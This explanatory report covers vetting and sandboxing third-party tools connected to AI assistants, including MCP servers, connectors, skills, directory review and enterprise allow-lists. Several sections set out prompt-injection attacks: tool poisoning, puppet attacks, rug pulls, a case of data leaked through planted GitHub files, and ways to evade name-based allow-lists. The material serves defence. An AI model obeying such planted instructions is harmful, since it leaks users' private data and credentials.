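# Vetting and sandboxing third-party tools connected to AI assistants

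## What a third-party tool is and what it can reach

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI assistant is a language model together with the application that runs it. The application connects the model to tools, which are functions outside the model that the assistant can call to do things like read a calendar, query a database or send an email. The companies that make assistants write some of these tools. Third parties write most of the rest, including software firms, hobbyists, a customer's own engineers and occasionally criminals who want to steal from users.

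Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to assistants through this protocol. For *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), Zha, Li and colleagues collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools from public catalogues and the code-hosting site GitHub.

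Vetting and sandboxing limit the risk of using third-party tools. Vetting means deciding, before a tool is connected, whether an assistant may use it. Sandboxing restricts the files, network addresses and system functions that a tool can use while it runs. Their effectiveness depends on how tool calls work and what access a tool gains when it is connected.

### One request, from message to answer

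Suppose a user has connected a weather server and asks whether New York is warm enough to go out without a coat. Before the model sees the question, the application requests a list of tools from the server. In the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply contains a tool's name (get_weather), a description in plain English ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool expects, in this case only a location. The application puts all of this in the model's context, the text the model works from, next to the user's message.

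The model now either answers directly or writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in the location. It doesn't run anything itself. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the application intercepts the request, routes it to the right server and passes the result back to the model. The weather server returns a line or two of text, in this case "72°F, partly cloudy." The model reads this text in its context and writes the answer the user sees.

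Longer jobs repeat the loop. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that writes documentation for a code project using two servers, one for local files and one for web pages. The model requests some source files, then perhaps a web page about a library the code uses, then a write to the output file. Each result enters the context before the model produces its next request. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the application stops it, for instance after too many calls. Neither server contains code that refers to the other, so only the model's output connects them.

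A tool's author gets text in front of the model twice, first in the description, before any call, and again in the result. The description can also change, because the protocol allows a server's list of tools to vary over time. An application that learns of a change will typically fetch the new list and give it to the model, even in the middle of a conversation.

### Servers, connectors, skills and plugins

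The first thing to find out about an assistant add-on is where its code runs. Add-ons go by several names, which do not reliably indicate this.

| Add-on | What it is | Where its code runs | Whose rights it uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local MCP server | A program that the application starts | The user's machine | The user's account on that machine |
| Remote MCP server | A service that the application reaches over the network | Its developer's machines | The account the user signs in with, or a shared key |
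| Skill | A folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts | Scripts run wherever the assistant runs commands; the instructions are only text | The assistant's own |
| Plugin | A package that can bundle skills, MCP servers and other add-ons | Depends on the parts | Those of all its parts together |

A connector is an MCP server, usually a remote one, made available inside an assistant. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user adds a connector to Claude by its web address, Claude contacts the server from Anthropic's infrastructure. The connection itself therefore gives the server no access to the user's disk. The connector gives Claude access to the online service behind it. Claude inherits each person's permissions in that service, according to Anthropic's support pages, so it cannot open a file that the person cannot open. However, a custom connector with a shared credential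 can reach whatever that credential allows, regardless of who is asking.

Local servers for Claude's desktop application can be packaged as desktop extensions, which run with the user's permissions. According to Anthropic's documentation, an extension can access only what the user can access, and it transmits no data unless its author designed it to. These limits do little to stop a malicious author, who can design an extension to collect data the user has access to and send it elsewhere.

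The terms for these tools also cause confusion. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, repeats a warning that people confuse local programs with remote servers and so misjudge how much access they are granting. The meaning of "plugin" isn't stable either. Since July 2026, the term has covered anything in a directory of skills, apps and app templates in ChatGPT, according to Drag's *MCP Server vs Connector vs Plugin vs Skill* (2026).

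### Code, text and credentials

A connected tool can gain three things, and each needs its own defence. The first is the ability to run code on a machine. The Model Context Protocol's official guide, *Connect to local MCP servers*, shows how to set up a file server for Claude's desktop application. The user lists the folders the server may use, such as Desktop and Downloads, and the application starts the server every time it launches. The guide also warns that the server "runs with your user account permissions" and can do anything to files that the user could do by hand. The folder list does not prevent this because it is only an argument passed to the server. A server written to respect the list will stay within it, but the operating system does not enforce it in this setup. Bühler and colleagues found that many MCP servers run as sub-processes of the assistant and inherit its privileges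 without isolation. They also found that popular servers most often need access to files, the network and environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts).

Tools can also feed text to the model. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, that the model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which are free text that the protocol does not validate. The model also reads any descriptions of individual inputs in a tool's schema. Language models cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions, so a model may follow an instruction planted in a description. A tool can therefore do harm even if the user connects it and never uses it. The security firm Trail of Bits uses the term "line jumping" for attacks like this that take effect before any tool runs.

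A tool's results carry the same risk, even when the tools involved and their developers are not malicious. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read such a file through a GitHub tool, the text in the file led the assistant to send out data from private repositories through a second tool.

Third-party tools can also reach credentials. A local server often receives an API key, a secret string that identifies a customer to an online service, in an environment variable. A remote server may receive a token when the user signs in, or a fixed key that the assistant stores and sends with every request. A local program can also read credentials that nobody gave it, such as the SSH keys on a developer's disk, which give access to other machines. Removing the tool does not cancel a copied key, so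 someone has to revoke it.

A local server can give the model text to read, hold credentials and run code on the user's machine. A remote server ordinarily does only the first two, though a bug can let it run code on the user's machine as well. Shen and colleagues cite a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a package that runs on the user's side of a connection. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine during sign-in, and the package was in use in hundreds of thousands of developer environments. A skill without scripts contains only text, but the model that reads it may have access to every other tool the user has connected.

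### Faulty, malicious and taken over

The faulty tool comes from an honest author who made a mistake. Zha and colleagues studied this case, assuming that the servers were not malicious. Their leading example is a server with two tools, one that runs commands but refuses those on a list of dangerous ones, and another that writes files. Each looks reasonable alone, but the second can write a blocked command into a script that the first then runs, because the check inspects only the command and not the script's contents. The researchers' scanner produced 150 reports on a sample of 100 servers, and analysts reproduced the reported effect in 124 of the reports. That figure measures how often the scanner was right, not the share of servers with flaws, but it does show that exploitable mistakes in honest servers are easy to find.

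A malicious tool is designed to cause harm from the start, though its code and descriptions may look clean on a quick read. In the third case, a legitimate tool changes hands or its behavior changes. Gaire and colleagues describe supply-chain attackers who insert tampered installers or rogue updates between the developer and the user. A review of the original version would correctly have found nothing wrong.

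Four terms for attacks recur in this field. The definitions and examples below come from Bühler and colleagues, who adapted an earlier scheme.

- Tool poisoning hides instructions in a tool's description. For example, the description of a function for looking up company data also directs the assistant to read confidential information stored at a particular location.
- In a puppet attack, the text of one tool changes how the assistant uses another. A poisoned description on one server can alter the address that an honest web-page tool on a second server is about to visit.
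- In a rug pull, the tool is harmless when the user approves it and changes afterwards. A weather tool might behave properly for three calls and then acquire a new description that tells the assistant to open a system configuration file and collect the API keys in it.
- Ordinary malicious code leaves the model alone. One server that claimed to look up places on Google Maps contained a function that quietly replaced Google's address with another one, assembled from character codes so that it was hard to spot in the source.

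The puppet attack is a particular problem for anyone who assesses tools one at a time, because the benign server does the damage, using rights that the user had good reason to grant. Inspecting that server would reveal nothing wrong.

### What the protocol leaves to the application

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host, the protocol's term for the assistant's application, responsible for security. The host controls which connections are allowed, enforces security policy and handles consent. The full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into one another.

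The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a message format, and much of what a bad tool does involves no messages. A local server can copy a user's SSH keys without sending anything to the assistant. The format also cannot establish that a program does what its description promises. The MCP specification states that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The project's developers take the same position on bug reports. Under MCP's *Security Policy*, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", the standard channel between application and local server "is not a sandbox", and whoever runs servers at reduced privilege is responsible for the isolation.

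The consent rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are weaker than they appear. The specification's overview says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but by its own convention such words are binding only in capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. The page on tools does use capitals, but it says only that a human SHOULD always be able to refuse a call. Shen and colleagues note that MCP also does not require cryptographic proof of who runs a server or whether its content has changed, so trust rests on a web address or a file path. The MCP security group lists server identity among the topics it is working on.

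Zha and colleagues say the burden falls mostly on individual servers, which have to check their inputs and limit their own powers. This is a fair account of how a careful developer prevents faults, but it doesn't help when the server's author is the attacker. In that case, only the application or something around it can intervene.

Many applications ask the user to approve tool calls before they run. Gaire and colleagues call this approval prompt the primary defence against such risks, and often the only one. A prompt can stop a bad call if the user reads it. But it comes too late to stop the model from reading a poisoned tool description, and it never appears for code that a local server runs by itself when it starts. The guide to local servers promises the user "full control" through approvals, which is true of what the assistant asks the server to do, but the server can also act without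 being asked.

The protocol therefore leaves others to settle who decides whether an assistant may connect to a tool, and what limits the tool if that decision was wrong.

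## Curated directories and organisation allow-lists

Assistant makers and employers usually decide which tools an assistant may connect to. Assistant makers run curated directories, which are catalogues of tools that they check before or after listing. These directories are mostly advisory, and Anthropic says that anyone with a connector's web address can add it to Claude as a custom connector even if the directory doesn't list it. Employers set allow-lists, which, if they work, prevent staff from connecting any tool that isn't listed.

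### From submission to label at Anthropic

Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a connector to Anthropic's Connectors Directory. The developer enters the web address of a running server, and the submission portal reads the list of tools directly from it. The portal groups the tools by their annotations, which are machine-readable hints about whether a tool only reads data or also changes it, and flags any tool that lacks them. The developer then writes the public listing, states whose online service the server calls and confirms having run every tool. The developer must also accept seven policy statements on matters such as payments, prompt injection (text intended to redirect the model) and the collection of conversation data. Anthropic accepts only remote servers by this route, so a developer who wants to distribute a local server has to put it in a plugin.

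Software then scans the submission for compliance with Anthropic's policy. By default, the connector gets the label "Community" and goes into the directory even if no person has looked at it. Before a user connects a Community connector, Claude displays a reminder that Anthropic has not reviewed it in depth.

Some connectors go on to a Verified review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. If the connector needs sign-in, a reviewer emails the developer to ask for test access. Developers cannot apply for a Verified review, but Anthropic may escalate listings that an automated assessment flags as highly useful to Claude's users. Because selection is based on usefulness rather than risk, a connector with broad powers and few users could stay at the Community level indefinitely.

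A checkmark shows that a connector is Verified, meaning that Anthropic tested its tools for quality and compatibility and that it met the directory policy at the time. Anthropic states that verification "isn't a security audit" and does not guarantee that the connector will work well. The developer runs the server and can change the tools after verification. Whether or not a connector is Verified, its tools get whatever access the user grants. Verified status adds only a few features, such as embedded web pages and separate server addresses for different customers.

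In May 2026, Anthropic's directory policy required every developer to supply a test account with sample data up front so that Anthropic could check that everything worked. Anthropic now tells developers in the portal not to enter credentials, and a reviewer requests an account only when a listing reaches Verified review. This change gets connectors listed faster, but a listing alone now provides less information. The directory also no longer accepts local servers packaged as desktop extensions, which it once listed.

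Anthropic reviews plugins more closely than connectors. It reads a plugin's files from its GitHub repository, runs a security scan on each version and, by default, has a human reviewer publish every version that passes. A version can fail if, for example, it sends data to an undisclosed destination. Connectors probably get less scrutiny because their code runs on the developer's machines, where Anthropic can call the tools but cannot read the code.

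### What the rejection rules catch

The most concrete rule is that a single tool can't both retrieve data and create, change or delete it. Anthropic rejects any tool that does, such as a catch-all tool called api_request with a parameter for the type of request, even if the description explains which requests are safe. The developer has to split it into a read-only tool and one or more tools that write, ideally with separate ones for creating, updating and deleting. A user or administrator can permit reading without permitting deletion only if the two are separate tools.

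Every tool must also have a title and an accurate hint, either readOnlyHint if it only reads or destructiveHint if it modifies or deletes. Claude can use these hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, so a false hint can lead it to skip a confirmation the user would have wanted.

A third group of rules covers the text the model reads. A description should state what the tool does and when to use it, without telling Claude how to behave. Anthropic rejects descriptions that direct Claude to tools the user didn't ask for, interfere with its use of other tools, send it elsewhere for instructions, promote products or contain hidden or encoded text. Tool poisoning and the puppet attack rely mainly on these techniques. Other rules exclude connectors that move money and require servers to call either the developer's own service or one the developer may legitimately pass requests to.

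Every server in the directory must meet these criteria, whatever its label, but some criteria are harder to check than others. A scan of the tool list can find a missing hint or a description full of commands. Somebody has to run a "read-only" tool to check that it only reads, and even then the server may be doing things with the data that no caller can observe. A functional test shows that a tool works on valid input, but a competent attacker's tool will also pass.

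Testing one tool at a time also misses harmful combinations, such as the command-running and file-writing tools that Zha and colleagues described. Each tool matched its description, so both would pass a functional test.

### How other operators review

OpenAI opened its directory to outside developers on 17 December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Its current rules, *Plugin guidelines*, cover a directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Tools can reach Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, through a Microsoft certification program or a gallery of what Microsoft calls federated connectors. On 29 October 2026, Google launched a directory of Google and third-party plugins for its coding tools (*Plugin Marketplace in Antigravity*).

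The Model Context Protocol project maintains the official MCP Registry. According to the project's *The MCP Registry*, it stores descriptions of servers and pointers to their code, mainly for other catalogues to copy.

| Directory | Who reviews | What they check | What a listing promises | After listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Community | Automatic scan | Compliance with policy | Screening, without review in depth | Developer can change the tools |
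| Anthropic, Verified | Scan, then reviewers | The function of each tool | Policy met at the time of review; no security audit | Developer can change the tools |
| OpenAI | Automatic checks and a review team | Test cases, hints, data returned | A minimum standard | Daily scans of tool definitions; removal possible without notice |
| Microsoft certification | Automatic validation, then manual review | Each tool, with adversarial scenarios for some | Certified status and a named publisher | Monitoring; developer resubmits significant changes |
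| Microsoft gallery | Microsoft, through a business contact | Quality, usefulness and safety | Search and fetch tools only | Each customer's administrator must approve |
| MCP Registry | No routine review | Publisher's control of the name | Little or no moderation | Maintainers can remove malware, spam, and illegal or broken entries |

These operators are fairly strict about identity. OpenAI requires individuals and businesses to verify who they are. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* also requires the developer to place a token on the server's web domain to prove control of it. Microsoft certifies only publishers who own or control the server's address, and an independent developer who doesn't own the underlying service has to find a partner who does. The MCP Registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher controls. These checks fill part of the gap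 in server identity that Shen and colleagues identified. They make impersonation harder, although a criminal can also register a domain.

For OpenAI's functional review, the developer supplies at least a demonstration account, a video and eight test cases, five in which the plugin should act and three in which it should decline. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists common reasons for rejection, including test cases that give wrong results, hints that don't match the tool's behavior and personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention. Since the developer writes the test cases, passing them mostly confirms that the tool does what its developer says. OpenAI also rejects generic tools that hide several operations behind one name, much as Anthropic does, and it requires a third hint for whether a tool reaches the open internet or other open-ended destinations.

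Microsoft's certification program, as the company described it in February 2026, tests servers that have AI-driven behavior or tools that act on user data. Microsoft tries normal, edge-case and adversarial scenarios, and the publisher must fix unsafe behavior before approval. In its gallery, Microsoft enables only tools that search and fetch, which is a cruder control but may be a stronger one. A gallery connector therefore shouldn't be able to delete a mailbox or send a message. However, the restriction depends on the read-only hint being true, and a tool that only reads can still return text with planted instructions.

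Directories differ more in how they handle tools after listing. OpenAI's daily scan holds back new and changed tool definitions until they pass automated checks, and removes deleted tools at once. But OpenAI keeps only the definition, not a copy of the server, so the code behind an approved description can change at any time. Microsoft has been tying the available tools less closely to review. It announced that servers behind its gallery connectors could update their tools without republishing, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*. The rollout was due to finish by July 2026.

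The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to the package registries that hold the code and to the catalogues that copy its entries. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" and rules out removing a server just because it has security vulnerabilities. When the registry launched in September 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project invited community members to report malicious entries for removal. A removed entry gets the status "deleted" but usually stays readable, and the operators of each downstream catalogue decide whether to drop it. A catalogue that copies the official registry without adding its own checks therefore offers very little vetting. The project doesn't intend assistants to read the registry directly for vetting.

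### When the host is the weak point

Most of these directories favour remote servers, so that users don't have to run a stranger's program on their own machines. But a remote server holds many customers' data and credentials in one place, which creates its own risk. In June 2025, for example, a connector from Asana, which makes project-management software, exposed customer data. In October a security flaw came to light at Smithery, which hosts MCP servers.

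Reading tool descriptions does little to reveal problems like these, because they can arise in the hosting even when the tools' developer is honest. Anthropic tells users that it doesn't run third-party connectors' servers or control how they handle data, so a directory label can't rule out these problems.

When a hosted server has a fault, the operator can repair it or switch it off for everybody, while a fault in a local program persists on every machine until the machine's owner updates the program. Hosting therefore replaces many small exposures with one large one that is easier to fix. This is an improvement only if the host separates its customers properly and limits what each credential can do.

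### The case for curation and the objections to it

Curation works best against impostors and careless but honest developers. Identity checks make it harder to publish a fake version of a well-known company's connector. Rules about splitting tools and labelling them correctly improve the tools for every user, including those who would never read a schema. People can also report a bad tool to the directory, and the operator can withdraw it. There is much less reason to trust curation against a patient attacker who controls the server and behaves well during review. The operators' published rules describe procedures but don't include the rate at which review catches harmful tools.

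The most obvious objection is the effort required of developers. OpenAI requires a demonstration account that contains sample data, works without a second sign-in step and remains available for later reviews. A software firm can manage that easily, but it is a lot to ask of someone who wrote a small tool in an evening. Another objection is delay. OpenAI gives no estimate of review times and refuses requests to speed them up, and Anthropic notes that human reviews take longer when the queue is long. To reduce the delay, Anthropic lists connectors first and reviews some of them later. This avoids most of the wait, but it also skips most of the review and relies on users understanding what "Community" means.

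The complaint about gatekeeping has some merit, because the rules mix safety with business. OpenAI wants plugins to offer functions that its products don't already have, and it bars plugins from selling digital goods or subscriptions. It also won't approve plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to other companies' services. Microsoft requires a signed legal agreement and an active relationship with one of its business development representatives for entry to its gallery. Some of these rules protect users. An unofficial connector, for instance, puts an extra party between the user and the service. But the rules can also exclude a small developer's safe and useful tool, and may admit a buggy one from a well-connected firm. OpenAI also reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time and for any reason, though developers can appeal.

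Users can often still add a tool that a directory has refused, either by entering its address or by finding it in an open marketplace where nobody has checked the tools. Strict curation therefore protects people only as far as they stick to the directory, which individual users are not obliged to do.

### Allow-lists that an organisation enforces

An employer can impose that obligation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, lets anyone connect any MCP server by default. An administrator can change this by placing a file called managed-mcp.json in a system folder that ordinary users cannot write to. Claude Code reads the file when it starts and loads only the servers listed there, apart from a few exceptions that the administrator controls. If a user tries to add another server, the command fails before anything contacts that server. According to Anthropic, a file with an empty list turns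 off nearly all MCP servers.

In a looser arrangement, users can choose their own servers, and Claude Code checks each one against the administrator's allow-list and deny-list in three steps.

1. It combines the entries from every settings file into one allow-list and one deny-list.
2. It blocks any server that matches the deny-list. Nothing overrides this.
3. If an allow-list exists, it loads only servers that match an entry, with exemptions for the organisation's own servers and some built-in ones.

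By default, the allow-list combines the administrator's entries with those in the user's own settings, so a user can widen it. To prevent this, the administrator has to turn on a separate setting, allowManagedMcpServersOnly. An organisation that deploys only the list may wrongly believe that users can't add to it. Deny-lists always combine, which is harmless because a user can only use them to block more servers.

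GitHub made a very similar system generally available for its coding assistant, Copilot, in August 2026. According to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), Copilot blocks a server if its configuration is malformed or can't be verified. If several layers of an organisation have their own lists, the server must pass all of them.

In both products the assistant's application enforces the rule, so it applies only in applications that implement it. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* gives an example from VS Code, its code editor. Developers can run the Claude and Codex agents in the editor as well as Copilot, but these agents cannot enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables both by default when such settings are present. Since version 1.147, administrators have been able to permit them again, but they then run without Copilot's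 controls on MCP servers, permissions and sandboxing.

Claude Code's managed file doesn't govern connectors that Anthropic's desktop application delivers to its own coding sessions. Those connectors follow the organisation's settings on claude.ai instead. An organisation that uses several assistants needs to configure and test the controls for each one separately. It should also tell its staff which servers it blocks, because Claude Code sometimes removes a blocked server from the list without explanation.

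These lists control only which servers an assistant loads, so a developer can still run the same server program by hand outside the assistant. Restricting which programs run on the machine requires other controls.

### Names, addresses and launch commands

An allow-list's reliability depends on how it identifies servers. In both Claude Code and Copilot, an entry can identify a server by its name, by its web address if it is remote, or by the command that launches it if it is local.

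Matching by name is the weakest method because the user chooses the name, which is only a label in their configuration. If an administrator allows a server called "github", a developer could give that name to any program, whether to get around the rule or because instructions on a website suggested it. A user can also get a blocked server past a name-based deny-list by renaming it. Anthropic states that a name entry "is not a security control" in either list, and GitHub describes name matching as a convenience only.

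Web addresses are better for remote servers because the address determines where the assistant connects. However, in Claude Code, a deny-list entry for https://staging.example.com/* blocks secure connections to that host only on the standard port, so connections on other ports get through unless the entry covers every port. A correct match also confirms only where the server is, and its tools may have changed since the administrator approved it.

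For local servers, the application compares the full launch command with the one on the list. The arguments must match exactly and in order, so a single extra option causes a refusal. Claude Code doesn't compare environment variables, though, and some of these change what a program loads when it starts, so an approved command could run unapproved code. The administrator can prevent this by defining the server centrally, including its environment variables. A command that downloads a package by name may also fetch a newer version than the one somebody reviewed. Amp, another coding assistant, checks local servers against a registry that the organisation chooses, and Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* states that approval applies to a package name, not a specific version.

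Both Claude Code and VS Code limit the damage from a careless name entry. Once an allow-list contains a web address, every remote server must match a listed address, and matching a name is no longer enough. The same applies to local servers and commands once the list contains a command. VS Code also repeats the check after it fills in any variables in a command or address, and an approved server must still satisfy the rule if a user edits its configuration.

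In September 2025, GitHub offered organisations an allow-list based on a private registry of approved servers. In *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025), GitHub acknowledged that the feature checked local servers by identifier alone, and promised that stricter matching of commands, arguments and environment variables would follow in October. By November, remote servers had to match on both name and address, according to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025).

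GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* still describes the registry method as matching by name or identifier only, and warns that users can bypass it by editing configuration files. If an organisation set up this method in 2025 and has not changed it since, any developer can get around it this way. GitHub no longer prioritises developing the registry method and recommends the managed settings instead.

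### Signed admission and a list for each server

The allow-lists described so far admit or refuse whole servers. An administrator who admits an email server so that the assistant can search messages may also admit a tool that deletes them. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an extension to MCP that separates the decision to admit a server from the decision to allow its tools. Metere works at Enclawed, which makes the software described in the paper, and designed the extension when the company wanted its assistant to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

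The proposal treats servers and tools separately. Each server publishes a short, digitally signed document at a fixed web address. The document identifies the server and its publisher and gives a clearance level for the sensitivity of the data the server may handle. The host (the assistant's application) keeps a fixed list of signing keys that the organisation trusts and the clearance levels each key can certify. Before connecting, the host checks the document against this list and stops at the first failure.

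- The document is well formed and describes an MCP server.
- It carries a signature and identifies the signing key.
- The key is on the host's list and has not expired.
- The organisation has approved that key for the level in the document.
- The signature matches the document's contents.
- The server's level is at least as high as the task requires.
- If the document lists permitted web hosts, the server is at one of them.

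The levels are ranked, and a server at level s satisfies a requirement r exactly when rank(s) ≥ rank(r). By default, Internal has rank 1, Confidential 2 and Restricted 3. Suppose a task requires Confidential, and a server presents a document that lists its level as Restricted, signed with a key that the organisation trusts only up to Internal. The rank is high enough and the signature is genuine, but the host refuses because the key's holder has no authority to grant that level. An attacker also can't raise the level by editing a signed document, because the signature would no longer match.

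The host keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server and checks every call against it. In the Gmail example, the list includes tools for listing labels, searching threads and creating drafts. If planted text causes the model to request a tool that deletes everything, the host blocks the call before any message leaves the machine, even if the server advertises that tool. A tamper-evident log records the decision. When a server's document fails its check, the software blocks it in strict mode and only warns in open mode.

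Metere tested the design with 31 attempts to disguise a forbidden tool's name and 12 invalid documents, and the host refused all of them. A language model then generated 27,025 more distinct tool names and 14,378 forged documents, which the host also refused. These extra attempts add little, because the host compares names exactly and verifies a signature, so a model without the signing key will fail for the same reason however many times it tries. The adversarial tests during development were more useful. They exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a document to its server. The final check on the list above fixes this weakness, but only for documents that include a list of hosts.

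Only part of the design has been tested in practice. Public servers, including Google's, generally don't publish the signed document yet, so for Gmail, Metere relies on a signed file that Enclawed ships with its software. In a live test against Gmail's server, the host allowed a permitted tool and blocked one that wasn't on the list. This is good evidence for the per-server tool list, and any assistant maker could adopt one without waiting for anyone else. The signed document becomes useful across companies only if many servers publish one in a common format, so Metere wants it in the MCP standard.

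Even with both parts in place, an admitted server can misuse the tools on its list, and the host doesn't inspect what passes through them. A permitted tool can keep its name while its inputs or behavior change. The design also has no quick way to revoke a stolen signing key, so a host would keep accepting documents signed with it until the key expired or the organisation updated its list of trusted keys.

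## Tools that users install from open marketplaces

Where no employer's allow-list applies, the user decides which tools to trust. Anyone can publish in an open marketplace, and its operator leaves most of the checking to users. ClawHub and skillsmp are open marketplaces for skills. Such marketplaces have grown very fast. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 15,082 skills in one marketplace in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later.

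### What the user sees and approves

A skill's folder contains a document called SKILL.md and any scripts or data the author included. To install the skill, the user copies the folder to a place where the assistant looks for skills. According to Pandey and colleagues, this copying is the only step the user approves. The assistant then follows the instructions in the document and runs the scripts, in a session that may already have access to a command shell, the user's files, a network connection and stored credentials.

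Installing a skill lets its author direct how the assistant uses the access its session already has, until someone removes the skill. It adds no new access. Suppose a developer's coding assistant can run commands and read a key to the company's cloud storage. If the developer installs a skill for formatting reports, the skill's author can write instructions that tell the assistant to use that key.

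The listing offers users limited help. Listings on skillsmp show a star count, and those on ClawHub show a download count. According to its documentation, skillsmp automatically scans skills at install time. ClawHub's documentation describes publishing and downloading but no mandatory review before publication. Pandey and colleagues report both policies but did not test them. Users can still read everything in a skill's folder, but this takes time and some ability to read code.

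Someone who adds a custom connector by its web address has even less information. There is no catalogue to provide a download count, identity check or scan, and the user can't read the remote server's code. The user sees the address, a list of tools with the developer's descriptions, and a sign-in page showing the permissions the connector will get. This is enough for a company's internal server, because the staff know who runs it. If the address came from a stranger's forum post, the user has little to judge by except the domain name.

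Some assistants, such as DeepSeek Harness, have many third-party plugins but no official marketplace. Harness is an open-source application from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for running assistants. It had 1.54 million daily active users on 4 November 2026 and about 35,000 plugins, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). Roughly 60% of active users had created or installed at least one plugin. Both the TechNode article and Chang's *DeepSeek Harness active users quadruple as plugin ecosystem expands* (2026) report that DeepSeek plans an official marketplace. For now, the "Community plugins" link on DeepSeek's website leads to a GitHub topic, a label that developers attach to their own code. Anyone can use the label, so it is not evidence that a plugin is safe.

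A bad plugin could do unusual damage in Harness because plugins supply nearly every part of it. DeepSeek lists sandboxes among those parts, and Huxiu's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), a Chinese commentary, also lists the component that asks the user for permission. A user who replaces either one with a stranger's version is trusting that stranger to limit what the rest of the system can do.

### A permission list that restricts nothing

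A skill's author can use the allowed-tools field in the header of SKILL.md to name tools that the skill needs. The format's specification defines these tools as pre-approved. In at least one major assistant, this means that they run without a confirmation prompt while all other tools remain available. A user familiar with phone apps might mistake the field for a list of permissions and expect a skill that lists only file reading to be unable to do anything else.

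A skill that summarises log files might list only a file-reading tool, which the assistant can then use without asking the user. If the skill's instructions also call for a shell command, the assistant can still run it, normally after asking. If the author had listed the shell too, the assistant would not ask. The list therefore lets an author remove the approval step for a tool but not restrict which tools the skill can use. Nothing checks the list against the contents of the skill's folder. The format also has no checkable way to declare that a skill reads credentials or environment variables, which a reviewer would particularly want to know.

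Pandey and colleagues compared declared tools with actual contents in 6,061 skill listings whose headers their software could read. Only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. Of those, 22% matched the skill's contents, 59% understated what the skill could do, and 39% overstated it. Some did both, for different capabilities. Skill authors most often left out shell and network access.

Listing too few tools gives readers a false picture of the skill, but the confirmation prompts stay on for the omitted tools. Listing too many is less common and probably more dangerous during a session, because it turns off prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. Authors on ClawHub declared tools more often than those on skillsmp (17.7% of readable listings against 9.9%) but less accurately, and 88% of their declarations listed too few tools, against 31% on skillsmp. A marketplace that showed these lists to users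 as permissions would mislead them most of the time.

### What the skills could do

The full sample contained 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers, with 3,947 listings from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. Pandey and colleagues sampled from the middle of each marketplace's popularity range, leaving out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and skills that nobody installs. The scans ran from 28 July to 25 August 2026.

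Each skill went through two tests. In the first, a language model read every file in the folder and recorded what the skill could do and any evidence of malicious intent. Fixed rules also checked for signs such as passwords in the code and invisible characters. In the second test, which covered all but three listings, an AI agent ran the skill in an isolated sandbox while software recorded its processes, tool calls and network activity. In most cases a model from a different company then assessed the record. Earlier researchers had mostly run only skills that already looked suspicious, and one team confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 this way. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly every skill, so they could measure ordinary ones too.

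The scanner rated 338 listings (5.4%) as threats, 206 of them malicious and 132 suspicious. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools published as skills. A security tester might have a good reason to install one, so whether a marketplace should carry them is a policy question. The share of skills designed to deceive the person installing them is probably well below 5.4%.

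Powerful skills were much more common than malicious ones. Half of the listings showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could contact outside addresses and 13% could reach credentials. Seven in ten had at least one of these or similar capabilities. The researchers also found 628 listings that combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Security researchers call this the "lethal trifecta" because text planted in the untrusted content could direct the assistant to send out the private data. These listings could leak data this way, but the count does not show that any of them did.

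Exposure scores are based on how much a skill can reach. Of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, four in five had no threat verdict. A reviewer looking only for hostile authors would pass all of these skills, but the skills could still cause harm through a mistake in their design or code, or an instruction planted in something the assistant reads.

Users learn little about what a skill can do from a trial run. Half of the listings could run a shell command, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox, because a single session uses only a small part of a skill's code. Reading the files flagged 303 listings as threats and running them flagged 44, but only 11 listings were flagged by both methods. Of the 2,871 listings that depended on outside software, 99% left the version of at least one dependency open, so the code that runs may change after a user has read it.

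### How reliable the figures are

When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 listings, the verdict was the same 84% of the time. Most changes were in listings that had already looked suspicious and scored near a threshold. Benign verdicts were about 98% consistent. Human reviewers also read every file in 140 randomly chosen benign listings and found no missed threats. Statistically, the scanner's miss rate among benign listings is therefore at most about 2.1%, so up to about 125 of the 5,971 such listings could still contain threats.

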